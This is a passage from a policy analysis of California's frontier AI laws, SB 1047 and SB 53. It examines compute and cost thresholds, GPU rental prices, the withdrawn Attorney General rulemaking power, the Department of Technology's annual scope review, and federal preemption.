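On these assumptions, 10^26 operations cost $100 million at a rent of $2.88 an hour for the H100 or $6.48 for the B200, and 2026 prices fall on both sides of these figures. Had SB 1047 become law, its effective threshold would have been about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in January 2026, when an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour. By September, at Ornn's H100 price, it would have returned to the statutory 10^26. A chip shortage would have widened the law without anyone deciding to widen it, and a glut could have narrowed it again.

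At the same H100 price, the agency could have lowered its compute threshold to 8.8 × 10^25 operations at most, a cut of 12%. Newer hardware seems to have changed this limit little so far, since on Ornn's prices an operation costs only about 9% less on a B200 than on an H100. That could change if developers move to 4-bit arithmetic, which the B200 performs roughly twice as fast. Because the bill counted a 4-bit operation the same as any other, the price per operation would roughly halve and the floor would rise to around 2 × 10^26.

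### Who worked out the cost

Under the bill, the developer estimated its own cost, and the estimate had to be reasonable. In the table, a run of just over 10^26 operations cost $95 million at October's transaction price and $123 million at the advertised median, so the developer's choice of price measure could have decided whether the bill covered the run. Timing also mattered, because Ornn's price for the H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, which raised the cost of the same run from $93 million to $114 million.

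Even data firms disagree about what the market was doing. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis of Ornn's data by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that found the B200's rent rose 120% during 2026. A rise of that size from Silicon Data's January price of just under $5 would bring the rent to almost $11, well above any price in the table. The bill also did not specify which contracts to average. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term Contracts* (2026) describes separate measures for immediate access and for one-year and two-year commitments. A company planning a training run of several months would usually want a commitment.

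Technical assumptions give developers still more room in estimating cost. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, at about 40% of the chips' rated speed for that format. Under those conditions, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $228 million at Ornn's September price of $3.28 an hour. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and full rated speed lowers the estimate to $46 million, which would be hard to defend as reasonable because no large training run comes near full speed. But a developer could plausibly have claimed 50% of rated speed instead of 40%, and with 8-bit arithmetic that change alone lowers the cost from $114 million to $91 million.

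The Attorney General could have challenged a company's cost estimate, but only after learning of it. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the bill, notes that a company that neither developed a covered model nor ran a computing cluster had no obligations, apart from a whistleblower rule for contractors. A company that concluded its model cost $98 million would not have had to file anything or explain its estimate to anyone. The records that cloud companies had to keep on large customers might have revealed the model, but not if the company ran its own cluster.

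Opponents raised the problem of measurement early, for a different reason. Several free-market policy groups signed the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) in June. They noted that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state, and feared that the regulator would go through companies' finances to check it. That fear was probably exaggerated. A calculation based on market prices needs a record of chips and hours, not a company's accounts, and the Legislature later removed the division the signatories had in mind.

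### The argument over the floor in 2024

Senator Wiener announced the $100 million condition at a town hall shortly before it appeared in the bill. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said, adding that he wanted the bill to be "light touch", according to Transformer's report of the event, *Wiener*. Ari Kagan, who spoke for one of the sponsors, described the target as a very small number of companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

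The $100 million cost floor was more reassuring than the compute threshold, because a founder or university researcher who has no idea how many operations a training run takes will know whether it costs $100 million. The agency also could not change the floor. Wiener had told the start-up investor Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz in a letter of 1 July that the regulator could revisit the 10^26 figure after 2027 (Tech Brew, 2024). That possibility was a threat to start-ups, and the fixed dollar amount protected them from it. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, described the cost condition as designed to exclude small companies' models.

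In a letter to Wiener of 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the $100 million floor "largely meaningless" because many AI start-ups had raised more than that from investors. But a company's total funding also pays for staff, offices and several models, while the floor applied only to the cost of compute for a single model. The firm also predicted that advancing technology would soon bring many start-ups under the bill, citing Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. But because the floor was set in dollars, cheaper chips raised the amount of compute a new model needed before the bill applied.

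The firm had a better point about fine-tuning, which at that date had no cost condition. It weakened the point by counting at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, because those models had used that much compute in their original training, and the bill's figure applied to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Even so, Wiener added the $10 million cost condition two weeks later.

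Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, objected for the opposite reason. He thought the 10^26 condition no longer mattered because the $100 million floor had replaced it. The original performance test would have made the law stricter over time, but now the law would grow weaker. Falling prices would let a developer use more compute without reaching the floor, and better methods would get more capability out of each operation. Suppose compute halves in price over two years and methods improve threefold a year, the low end of the range quoted earlier. A developer who spends $99 million then gets the equivalent of 18 times as much training as two years earlier, and remains exempt.

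Mowshowitz nonetheless thought the damage might be small. He expected the largest developers to soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, so any model below the floor would already have been surpassed. That defence works if the law is meant to follow the leaders, but it fits the final text less well, because that text aimed at a fixed level of danger. Some of the best models also cost less than the floor. According to a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models when it came out in early 2025, had used less than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars (quoted in Willison, 2025). Even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold far enough to reach such a model, the cost floor would still have excluded it.

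The coalition of policy groups objected that the bill could treat rivals unequally. One company might train a model that cost just over the floor and be subject to the bill for as long as the model was in use, while a competitor could train the same model six months later, at lower prices, and not be covered. The bill did allow that result, which would have been hard to justify on safety grounds because the two models would be equally dangerous. In 2026, when the price of renting computing power was rising, the floor would instead have favoured whoever trained first.

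Legislative staff saw the cost floor's main weakness before SB 1047 passed. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that the Legislature might have to change the floor if a run of 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm. So the bill's drafters accepted that they would need a new law in that case, in exchange for giving small companies a guarantee that no official could withdraw. SB 53 instead protects small companies with an annual revenue test that is separate from the compute threshold, so falling chip prices cannot raise that threshold.

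## The 2025 draft that gave the power to the Attorney General

On 8 July 2025, Senator Wiener amended SB 53 to give the Attorney General, the elected head of California's Department of Justice, the power to update the law's scope. On 5 September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology, in a round of changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

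Unlike SB 1047, which defined covered models, this draft defined covered companies. A "large developer" was anyone who had trained, or begun to train, at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. A large developer had to publish a safety protocol covering all its foundation models except those that posed no material catastrophic risk, and the protocol had to identify any models it left out. Changing the definition would therefore have moved entire companies into or out of the law.

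That definition would have applied until the end of 2026. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General's regulations would have defined "large developer", with the original definition as the default until the Attorney General adopted a new one.

At the hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to add a second condition to the default definition, limiting it to developers with more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The version of 2 September raised that to $500 million, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote. In the version the committee printed in July, the revenue condition was part of the default definition, so a regulation could have replaced it along with the compute threshold. Start-ups would then have had to rely on the requirement that any regulation apply to "well-resourced large developers at the frontier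 of artificial intelligence development", which was a weaker guarantee than SB 1047's fixed cost floor.

### Duty or permission

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the power inconsistently in its analysis for the July hearing. The list of provisions says the bill "permits" the Attorney General to update the definition, but the commentary says the Attorney General "is required" to do so from 2027.

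The bill's text, which the committee printed in the same document, supports the first reading. It provides that the Attorney General "may adopt regulations" on or before 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The bill would have added this section to the Business and Professions Code, which treats "may" as permissive. The same section uses "shall" for the factors the Attorney General had to consider. The default definition also makes sense only if the Attorney General might adopt nothing by the deadline. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), an August analysis, says the bill "authorizes" the regulations. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, a commentary by a firm that follows state legislation, also read the power as optional.

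The yearly timetable had almost no effect because the draft said only that the Attorney General "may" act. The California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby, pointed this out in a joint letter with technology trade groups. They argued that the Attorney General could just as easily review the definition every five years, and that a legislative committee reviewing the law each year might keep the definition more current. The Chamber was right about the text, because a court could have enforced SB 1047's "shall", but nobody could have sued the Attorney General for leaving an optional power unused.

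Cost gave the Attorney General another reason not to use the power. The Department of Justice told the Assembly Committee on Appropriations that the bill would cost it about $2 million a year, which it could not absorb, for outside consultants and eight staff, made up of attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The estimate listed setting up the reporting system, reviewing incidents, investigating, publishing reports and enforcing the law, but not writing a new definition of a frontier company.

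### A choice of measures

The 2025 draft would have let the Attorney General change what the law measured, whereas SB 1047 would have let the agency change only the numbers. The committee expected compute to become a poorer guide to danger as training grew more efficient. It wrote that a new definition might use model capabilities or a company's financial resources "rather than raw compute alone". It quoted with approval the Working Group's description of the European Union's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider a model's size, energy use, test results or number of business users as well as compute. New York's RAISE Act, a similar bill that had recently passed both houses of that state's legislature, gave nobody a comparable power.

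The required phrase limited this freedom. A definition that covered every developer whose model passed some danger test would have included small companies, which are not "well-resourced". The Attorney General could have used capability to help identify the frontier, but would have had to keep some test of resources. The Chamber objected that the bill tied its adaptability to the size of the developer instead of the risk of the model, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that smaller firms can match the capabilities of large ones.

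The phrase also tied the law to the leading companies, whereas SB 1047's final text had aimed at a fixed level of danger. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computation used in the biggest training runs was growing fourfold each year. An Attorney General who kept pace with that growth would have raised a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2027 to 1.6 × 10^27 by 2029. A company whose best model used 5 × 10^26 operations in training would then have fallen outside the law, although its model was no safer than before.

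### The one-way limit

The draft included a provision for risks from developers outside the definition. If the Attorney General determined that "less well-resourced developers", or developers "significantly behind the frontier", might create substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to report promptly to the Legislature with a proposal for managing it. The Attorney General could not bring those developers under the law without a new statute authorising it.

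Because the draft joined the two descriptions with "or", meeting either one was enough to exempt a developer. A small company with one of the best models in the world would have been exempt, and so would a rich company whose model was two years out of date. The Attorney General could still have lowered the compute threshold, but only to reach well-funded companies that had kept up with the leaders on less compute. The Attorney General would have had more freedom to release companies from the law by regulation, as long as the definition still covered the leading ones.

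The limit would also have given a cautious Attorney General a reason not to use the power. The default definition covered every company above 10^26 operations and the revenue threshold, however far it had fallen behind the leaders, but any regulation had to leave out companies significantly behind the frontier. With dozens of models forecast to exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, an Attorney General who worried about companies behind the frontier would have covered more of them by leaving the default in place.

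The draft did not define its key words. "Well-resourced" could have meant revenue, money raised from investors or the number of chips a company owned. An Attorney General who counted investment could have covered a start-up with billions of dollars in funding and almost no sales. This also made the limit less reliable for small companies, because the Attorney General would have decided, at least until someone sued, who was well-resourced and how far behind counted as "significantly" behind.

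The bill also made a drafting slip in defining "catastrophic risk" as a risk arising from "a large developer's" work on a foundation model. Under a literal reading, companies that were not large developers could not create such a risk, so the duty to report on them could never have arisen. A court would probably have ignored the slip to avoid making that duty pointless.

Supporters presented the limit as a reassurance. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that whatever the Attorney General did, the law would reach only well-resourced developers at the frontier, and that covering anyone else would take legislation. The Chamber disliked the limit but acknowledged in its letter that a safety law has to respond quickly to new capabilities while keeping officials from stifling smaller innovators or redefining the law's scope without legislative oversight. It wanted the rules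 to respond to all the relevant evidence, including evidence about small developers, but also objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered or unchecked authority". Both demands are hard to meet at once unless the Legislature itself acts on the evidence every year.

The limit was a reasonable way to divide the decision between the Attorney General and the legislature. Coverage adds little burden for a company that already publishes safety protocols, and the Secure AI Project said that the leading companies were doing most of this voluntarily. The burden would be much heavier for a firm of thirty people, so the case for leaving that decision to elected legislators is stronger. The drawback was a delay in cases where the Attorney General had already found a substantial risk.

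### Three tests for a new definition

Before adopting a definition, the Attorney General had to consider other governments' thresholds and the views of interested groups, much as the agency would have under SB 1047. The 2025 draft added three practicality tests from the Working Group's report: how early a developer could know that the law would cover it, how simple the question was to answer, and whether anyone other than the developer could check the answer.

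| Test | A measure that passes | A measure that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Early determination | Training compute, which a developer can calculate from the model's design and the amount of data | A score on a virology exam, which nobody can know until the model exists |
| Simplicity | Gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, which is already in the company's accounts | The cost of compute at average market prices, which depends on the choice of chip, contract and assumed efficiency |
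| External verifiability | A score on a public benchmark for a model on sale, which anyone with access can reproduce | Total compute on a company's own chips, for which only the company holds the records |

SB 1047's cost floor would not have been simple enough. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, criticized SB 53 for using a $100 million "compute cost threshold", but the bill contained no such threshold. The criticism would have been fair if the Attorney General had adopted one.

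Compute and capability scores do well on different tests. Compute does well on early determination but badly on verification, unless the developer rents its chips from a cloud company. It also does less well on early determination than it first appears to, because the July amendments counted later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. A developer could have stayed below 10^26 operations in the original training run and passed that threshold months later while improving the model. Outsiders can check capability scores, but only once the model is available.

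Revenue comes closest to passing all three, at least for companies that publish audited accounts. But it measures nothing about AI, and a supermarket chain can easily meet the threshold, so revenue can only narrow a definition that some other measure has already set. The July version of the revenue test was simple partly because it counted only the developer's own revenue. This left a loophole for an AI laboratory owned by a much larger company, which might have had few sales in its own name. SB 53 as enacted adds the revenue of affiliates, which makes the test slightly harder to apply and much harder to avoid.

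The draft required the Attorney General only to take each test into account, "with an aim toward" earlier, simpler and more verifiable determinations, and it added "if possible" to the first two. The office could therefore have chosen a capability threshold, even though such a threshold fails the test of early determination. A late determination would have done less harm than under SB 1047, which required safety measures before training began. The main duties in the 2025 draft were to publish a protocol, report on each model at release and report serious incidents, so a developer that learned from its final tests that the law applied could still have written its release report. If a developer unknowingly failed to publish a document and nobody was in danger, it would have faced no penalty for a first violation as long as it published the document within 30 days of a notice from the Attorney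 General.

The Attorney General could also have combined measures. A definition might have covered any well-funded company that began a training run above 10^26 operations or whose released model matched the leading models on a set of named tests. Most companies would then have known before training whether they were covered, and the second condition would have covered efficient models that a compute threshold alone would miss.

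### One office to define the law and enforce it

The final version of SB 1047 had separated the power to set the threshold from the power to enforce the law. The 2025 draft gave both to the Attorney General, with no board to approve the regulations. Only the Attorney General could sue under the draft. The July amendments set penalties of up to $10,000 for a harmless and unknowing violation and up to $10 million for a repeated, knowing violation that put lives at risk.

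A prosecutor who also writes the definition can draft it with a particular company in mind. An Attorney General investigating a developer that was about to fall below the threshold would have been tempted to redraw the definition to keep that developer covered, and a court might have had trouble telling this from an honest update. A lenient Attorney General could have redrawn it to exclude a politically connected company.

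Some protections remained, because a regulation has to be general, the public can comment on it, and a company can challenge it in court. The Attorney General also answers to voters. California had combined rule-writing and enforcement before. Its 2018 consumer privacy law gave the Attorney General both jobs, although voters moved most of the rule-writing to a specialised agency in 2020. The Chamber's word "unfettered" was an exaggeration, because the frontier standard and the one-way limit still applied. Its objection that officials without expertise should not redefine the law's scope was stronger, given the staff the Department of Justice planned to hire.

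The draft would have been somewhat easier to attack as an unlawful delegation than SB 1047, because the Attorney General could have replaced both the measure and the number with no independent body to check the change. But the Legislature had made the basic policy choice, to regulate rich companies at the frontier, and had expressly kept the decision about everyone else for itself. Under the California decisions since *Kugler*, that would probably have been enough for the delegation to be upheld.

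Combining the roles also had an advantage, because the Attorney General, unlike the agency under SB 1047, would have received incident reports, whistleblowers' complaints and, from 2030, summaries of outside audits. Under the July amendments, developers also had to report the first time a model reached one of their own danger thresholds. The Attorney General would therefore have had better evidence about the leading companies than any other state office. The evidence would have been much thinner for the developers covered by the one-way limit, since companies outside the definition had no duty to report anything. For those developers, the Attorney General would have depended on tips from the public and published research.

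So the draft gave the Attorney General binding power where the state would have had the most information and an advisory role where it would have had the least. This was sensible, but it depended on an Attorney General who chose to look for risks, because the draft didn't require anyone to do so. Even the report to the Legislature was compulsory only after the Attorney General had found a substantial risk. With an inactive Attorney General, California would have had a fixed threshold and no regular review of it. The enacted law at least requires a review every year.

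## SB 53: an annual report that only the Legislature can turn into law

SB 53 as enacted requires the Department of Technology to review the law's scope by 1 January 2027 and every year after that (Business and Professions Code, section 22757.14). The department must assess recent evidence and recommend to the Legislature "whether and how to update" three of the law's definitions. It may recommend no change, and the definitions stay as they are until the Legislature passes a new law.

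### Three definitions and five factors

| Term | Definition in force | What an updated definition should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | A foundation model with more than 10^26 operations in training, including later modifications | Foundation models at the frontier of AI development |
| Frontier developer | A person who has trained such a model, or has started to | Developers of frontier models "who are themselves at the frontier" |
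| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | "Well-resourced" frontier developers |

All three targets refer to the leading models and companies, as the Attorney General draft did, so the department would tend to recommend raising the compute threshold as the largest training runs grew.

Under the current text, anyone who "has trained" a frontier model is a frontier developer, with no time limit, so a company that trained one in 2025 and then left the business would still be a frontier developer in 2035. Under the second target, the department could recommend dropping such companies from the definition.

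The whistleblower protections that SB 53 added to the Labor Code use the act's definition of "frontier developer". If the Legislature narrowed that definition to companies near the frontier of AI development, employees of the excluded companies would also lose those protections. The department's instructions don't mention this effect.

In making its recommendations the department must take into account:

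- similar thresholds in international standards or in federal law, guidance or regulations on catastrophic risk;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a person can tell, before training or releasing a model, whether the law will apply;
- how simple that question is to answer;
- whether anyone other than the developer can verify the answer.

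The last three are the practicality tests from the Attorney General draft. For the first, the department "shall align" with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes, whereas SB 1047 only required its agency to consider federal thresholds.

The argument for aligning definitions is that companies would otherwise face a different test in each state. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and would cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The foundation, a free-market think tank, warns that definitions from five or ten more states would make compliance harder, and suggests that states follow the same national and international standards.

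By the summer of 2026, however, there was little federal law to align with. On 2 June President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to voluntarily submit their leading models for government review 30 days before release. *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models* (Burg and Worcester, 2026) describes a process that decides which models are covered by assessing their "advanced cyber capabilities". An executive order like this is at most federal guidance, so the department would have to consider it but would not have to align with it. It would also be a poor template for California. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* criticizes the government for planning to classify the benchmarking and for not explaining what makes a model covered. A developer could hardly know in advance whether a secret test would cover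 its model, and outsiders could not check the result.

None of the five factors concerns how dangerous any model is. That question falls under the department's general duty to assess recent evidence, but the department is badly placed to get the best evidence. Developers send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, and the larger companies also send it confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally. Employees of AI companies can report dangers to the Attorney General. Either office may share incident reports and employees' reports with other state agencies, but neither has to. This permission does not cover the confidential summaries, which the Office of Emergency Services must restrict to staff with a specific need to know.

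Both offices will send the Legislature anonymised yearly summaries of the reports they receive, starting on 1 January 2027. The department's first recommendations are due the same day, so it will have to write them without the summaries unless the offices share drafts.

### What the department cannot do

Several published accounts overstate the department's power. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, published in Lawfare, says that the department "can update this definition" and advises it on how to do so. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, describes the definitions as "to be updated annually", but only the recommendations are annual. Gluck (2025), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, credits the department with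 "broader regulatory authority" in her summary, then correctly explains in the table below it that the department's recommendations require legislative adoption.

Under SB 53, the department cannot issue rules, demand information from developers or investigate them. The threshold will not update automatically in January 2027, and will stay at 10^26 operations unless the Legislature changes it, whatever the department recommends.

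The belief that the Attorney General can change the definitions has an official source. The Senate's floor analysis, prepared for the final vote on SB 53, includes a statement from Senator Wiener's office that the bill "authorizes the Attorney General to adjust the scoping of the bill", and quotes a sponsor's letter to the same effect. Both passages describe the version before the amendments of 5 September. Elsewhere the analysis describes the department's role accurately, so senators had two conflicting accounts of who could change the law's scope. Wiener himself told an Assembly hearing on 11 September that the Attorney General "will no longer have the authority to issue regulations" and that the department would recommend changes to the Legislature instead (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025, hearing transcript).

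The yearly review is mandatory, though some readers treat it as optional. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in the synopsis of its September analysis that the department "may offer guidance to the Legislature", but the same analysis lists the review among the bill's requirements, and the enacted text also requires it.

### What it may propose

The department's recommendations have no legal force, but they can deal with far more than SB 1047's agency could have touched.

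| Question | SB 1047's agency, by regulation | The department, by recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Raise or lower the compute number | Yes | Yes |
| Change the dollar test | No | Yes, including the $500 million revenue figure |
| Replace compute with a test of capability | No | Yes |
| Change how a developer counts fine-tuning | Only the 3 × 10^25 threshold | Yes |
| Effect | Binding once the Board of Frontier Models approved | None until the Legislature passes a new law |

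Curl raises two problems with applying SB 53 to the many companies that adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. First, if the compute that SB 53 counts includes another company's original training run, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by adapting one of the Qwen models, which it uses extensively, for customer service. Airbnb would also have the heavier duties, because its revenue is far above $500 million. Second, the Chinese company Alibaba did not disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor the state could be sure whether Airbnb was covered.

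The definition of "frontier developer" seems to answer part of this, in a clause Curl does not discuss. The clause requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Airbnb has not used the computing power that Alibaba did, so on that reading it is outside the law. But so are companies such as Cursor and Harvey, whose products could come close to the leading models if the companies fine-tuned a strong open-weight model. Curl suggests counting all the compute behind a model while limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial business in developing AI.

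The other problem Curl raises is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can come close to the larger one's abilities with much less compute, so a company could train a very large model, distil it, and release a product that falls below 10^26 operations. Curl thinks the law may need to count the larger model's compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Gluck's comparison. The department could recommend either approach.

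The department could also recommend a capability test. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, calls training compute a workable proxy but argues that definitions need to be "dynamic and capability-focused". The main obstacle is SB 53's instruction to favour definitions that people can apply early, but the department need only do so "if possible".

The review leaves out "foundation model", the broader term on which "frontier model" depends, so updating the three definitions would still leave specialised biological models outside the law. The law also does not require the department to look for dangerous models behind the frontier. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, might come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may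 be needed at that time". The enacted law dropped the Attorney General's duty to report such a risk, though the department could raise the subject on its own initiative because its report is not binding.

### The rulemaking power SB 53 does grant

SB 53 does delegate some rulemaking. Section 22757.13 lets the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, adopt regulations that designate federal rules as a substitute for SB 53's own incident reporting. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter, and it aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

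A developer that wants to use the substitute must tell the office. After that, it meets California's incident-reporting rules by meeting the federal ones, and failing to meet the federal standard violates state law. This holds even if the federal document is guidance that the federal government could not enforce. If the federal rule later weakens and no longer meets the conditions, the office must revoke its regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the arrangement a safe harbor.

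The power requires judgment, because officials must decide whether two reporting systems are equivalent. But regulations under it can change only how a covered company reports an incident, not which companies the law covers. The Legislature was therefore willing to let an agency write binding rules about compliance, and reserved for itself only the decision about which companies must comply.

The power to designate federal rules could also leave the state with less information. A designated federal rule does not have to require reports to California, so a developer could satisfy SB 53 by reporting only to the federal government. The yearly incident summary would then omit that developer's incidents, and the department would lose some of the evidence it needs to recommend a sensible definition.

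### The first report

The California Department of Technology began collecting evidence in the first half of 2026. On its web page for the review, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it invited anyone to comment through an online form with fields for each of the three definitions. By mid-May the department had also set up a mailing list and announced information sessions on how to submit comments. It would consider only comments that arrived before 1 June, and it reserved the right to publish all of them with the submitters' names. It had not posted a draft or announced plans to seek comments on one.

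The form's instructions were to leave out confidential or proprietary information. That is sensible because the state may publish the comments, but it means a company could not use the form to disclose in confidence how much compute it used to train its models, the figure that the main definition depends on.

Trump signed his order on reviewing leading models the day after the closing date, and two members of Congress published a draft federal AI law two days later. The department can still consider both, but people who responded on time could not say how California should react to them.

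California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's public register of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, showed no report on file in August 2026, almost five months before the deadline.

The state has published less about who will do the work. The Senate's floor analysis took its cost estimates from the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, which had examined the version of the bill that assigned the review to the Attorney General. The estimates include the Department of Justice's costs and $2.5 million for planning a public computing cluster, but nothing for the Department of Technology's review, so legislators voted for the review without a published estimate of its cost.

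The Department of Justice later asked for money to carry out its own duties under the law. *DOJ Anticipates Consulting Opportunity, Developing IT Needs* (Eyragon) shows that the request included around $250,000 a year for consultants. The Department of Technology had two items on the 28 April agenda of the California Assembly Budget Subcommittee No. 5 on State Administration (2026), and both concerned broadband. This is weak evidence that the department's annual review has no budget of its own, because a department can cover small jobs from existing funds and the subcommittee holds other hearings. A small staff drawn from other duties would find it hard to judge competing claims about training compute or capability tests.

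In May, the department's page still listed the definitions Newsom had signed. Ordinary bills from the 2026 session take effect on 1 January 2027, the day the department's first report is due, so the Legislature would have drafted any amendment from that session without the department's formal advice. Newsom leaves office days later. Officials in his administration will write the report, but his successor will decide whether to sign any bill that follows.

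### Late, thin or ignored

Legislatures ask for many reports and read few of them closely, so it is reasonable to doubt that this one will matter. SB 53 attaches no consequence to a missed deadline. Someone with a stake in the law could ask a court to order the department to produce the report, but a lawsuit is expensive and would yield only a set of recommendations. The main pressure to file on time is publicity, since the state's register lists each due date with a space for the filing date, and anyone can see when an agency is late.

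A report delivered on time could still be of little use, and the department's record gives some reason for concern. Another law requires it to keep an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems used across state government, meaning software that makes or shapes important decisions about people. The department relied on a survey of state agencies and reported in 2025 that none of them used any, although the state's prisons use an algorithm to score inmates' risk of reoffending. Its review under SB 53 has the same weakness, because it will depend on what AI companies choose to publish or submit, and they have more at stake in the answer than the state agencies did.

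The duty to report will probably continue until it is repealed. Section 10231.5 of the Government Code generally requires a bill that creates a reporting duty to end that duty within about four years, but SB 53 sets no end date. The state's register gives the end date as "N/A" and already lists deadlines up to 1 January 2039. Section 10231.5 is a rule for drafting bills, and an ordinary statute cannot prevent a later Legislature from passing a law that departs from it. A continuing duty is useful because the technology will keep changing, though the report may get less attention each year if it repeats the same advice.

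Inaction by the Legislature is a bigger danger than a late report. SB 53 does not require a committee to hold a hearing on the recommendations, or anyone to introduce a bill. California has a stronger process for reorganising its own government. The Governor can send the Legislature a reorganisation plan, which takes effect unless one of the two houses votes it down within 60 days. The Government Operations Agency was created this way. Under a similar rule, a recommended compute threshold would have taken effect unless the Legislature rejected it. But that would have delegated power to the department recommending the threshold, which would have faced much the same complaint about unelected officials as SB 1047's agency.

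Defenders of SB 53's design can fully answer that complaint because elected legislators decide which companies the law covers. The design also avoids questions about unlawful delegation.

Supporters of the annual report can also argue that it makes the law easier to amend well. In 2024, legislative staff relied partly on leaked figures about GPT-4 to assess the fine-tuning threshold. A public report with comments from named companies and researchers would give future staff better evidence. A legislator who wanted to lower the threshold could cite the state's own experts, and opponents would have to explain why those experts were wrong. Because the department is part of the Governor's administration, the Governor is also less likely to veto a change it proposes. But its officials may avoid proposing anything the Governor would dislike.

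These are good reasons to have the report, but they do not show that the Legislature will act on it. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the law firm Orrick says that the law "is designed to evolve" and expects the recommendations to help its scope keep pace with the industry. Orrick correctly describes them as recommendations to the Legislature, but the law will change only when the Legislature votes to change it.

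If an outdated threshold covers too many companies, it does less harm under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047, because SB 53's lighter duties are a modest burden on a small company that the law no longer needs to cover. Covering too few companies matters more. If a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations causes deaths, its developer has no duty to report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, even if the developer has also trained a frontier model. SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

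### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt, or override, state law by passing a federal law on the same subject. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. At the September 2025 hearing, Wiener said that a single federal regulation would be ideal, but that Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law and he did not expect it to pass one on AI.

Federal politicians have kept trying to restrict state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its most consequential provision would preempt state AI laws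 for three years, according to the *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The newsletter also reported that the leaders of both chambers had not backed the draft, and that labour groups, civil liberties organisations and important House Democrats opposed it.

A federal bill can discourage a state from amending its law even if the bill is unlikely to pass. Committee time in Sacramento is limited, and legislators may not want to spend it refining a definition that Congress could make irrelevant. Widening the definition would also create opponents among the newly covered companies, which could ask Congress or the federal Justice Department for relief. Legislators who like SB 53 might therefore reasonably prefer not to amend it.

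Aligning SB 53 with a federal definition would make it harder to portray as part of an unworkable patchwork, and the department must recommend doing so where it is consistent with the law's purposes. But federal inaction strengthens Wiener's argument that California should keep its own rules. These pressures are most likely to affect which kind of amendment passes, because raising the threshold or copying a federal definition would attract less opposition than extending the law to efficient models or smaller companies.

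If Congress suspended state AI laws for three years, the department would probably still have to write its reports. The duty applies to a state department, not to AI companies, so a federal law aimed at state regulation of AI would be unlikely to affect it. When the suspension ended, legislators would have three more years of recommendations, and the threshold would still be 10^26 operations unless they had changed it.

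## Why the power to update was withdrawn

After SB 1047 was vetoed, Senator Wiener put a version of its binding power to update the law's scope into SB 53 in July 2025. On 5 September the Assembly replaced that power with a yearly report from the Department of Technology. The Assembly passed the bill a week later.

Legislative staff wrote at the time that the power was withdrawn because opponents had raised concerns, and this is the only documented explanation. The Governor's administration may also have wanted the Attorney General to play a smaller part. The September amendments are consistent with that, but the staff who described them did not mention this motive. Three other explanations are unsupported: that Newsom's veto had ruled out agency updating, that the Working Group he convened had advised against it, and that the power cost too much.

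### Eight weeks in the Assembly

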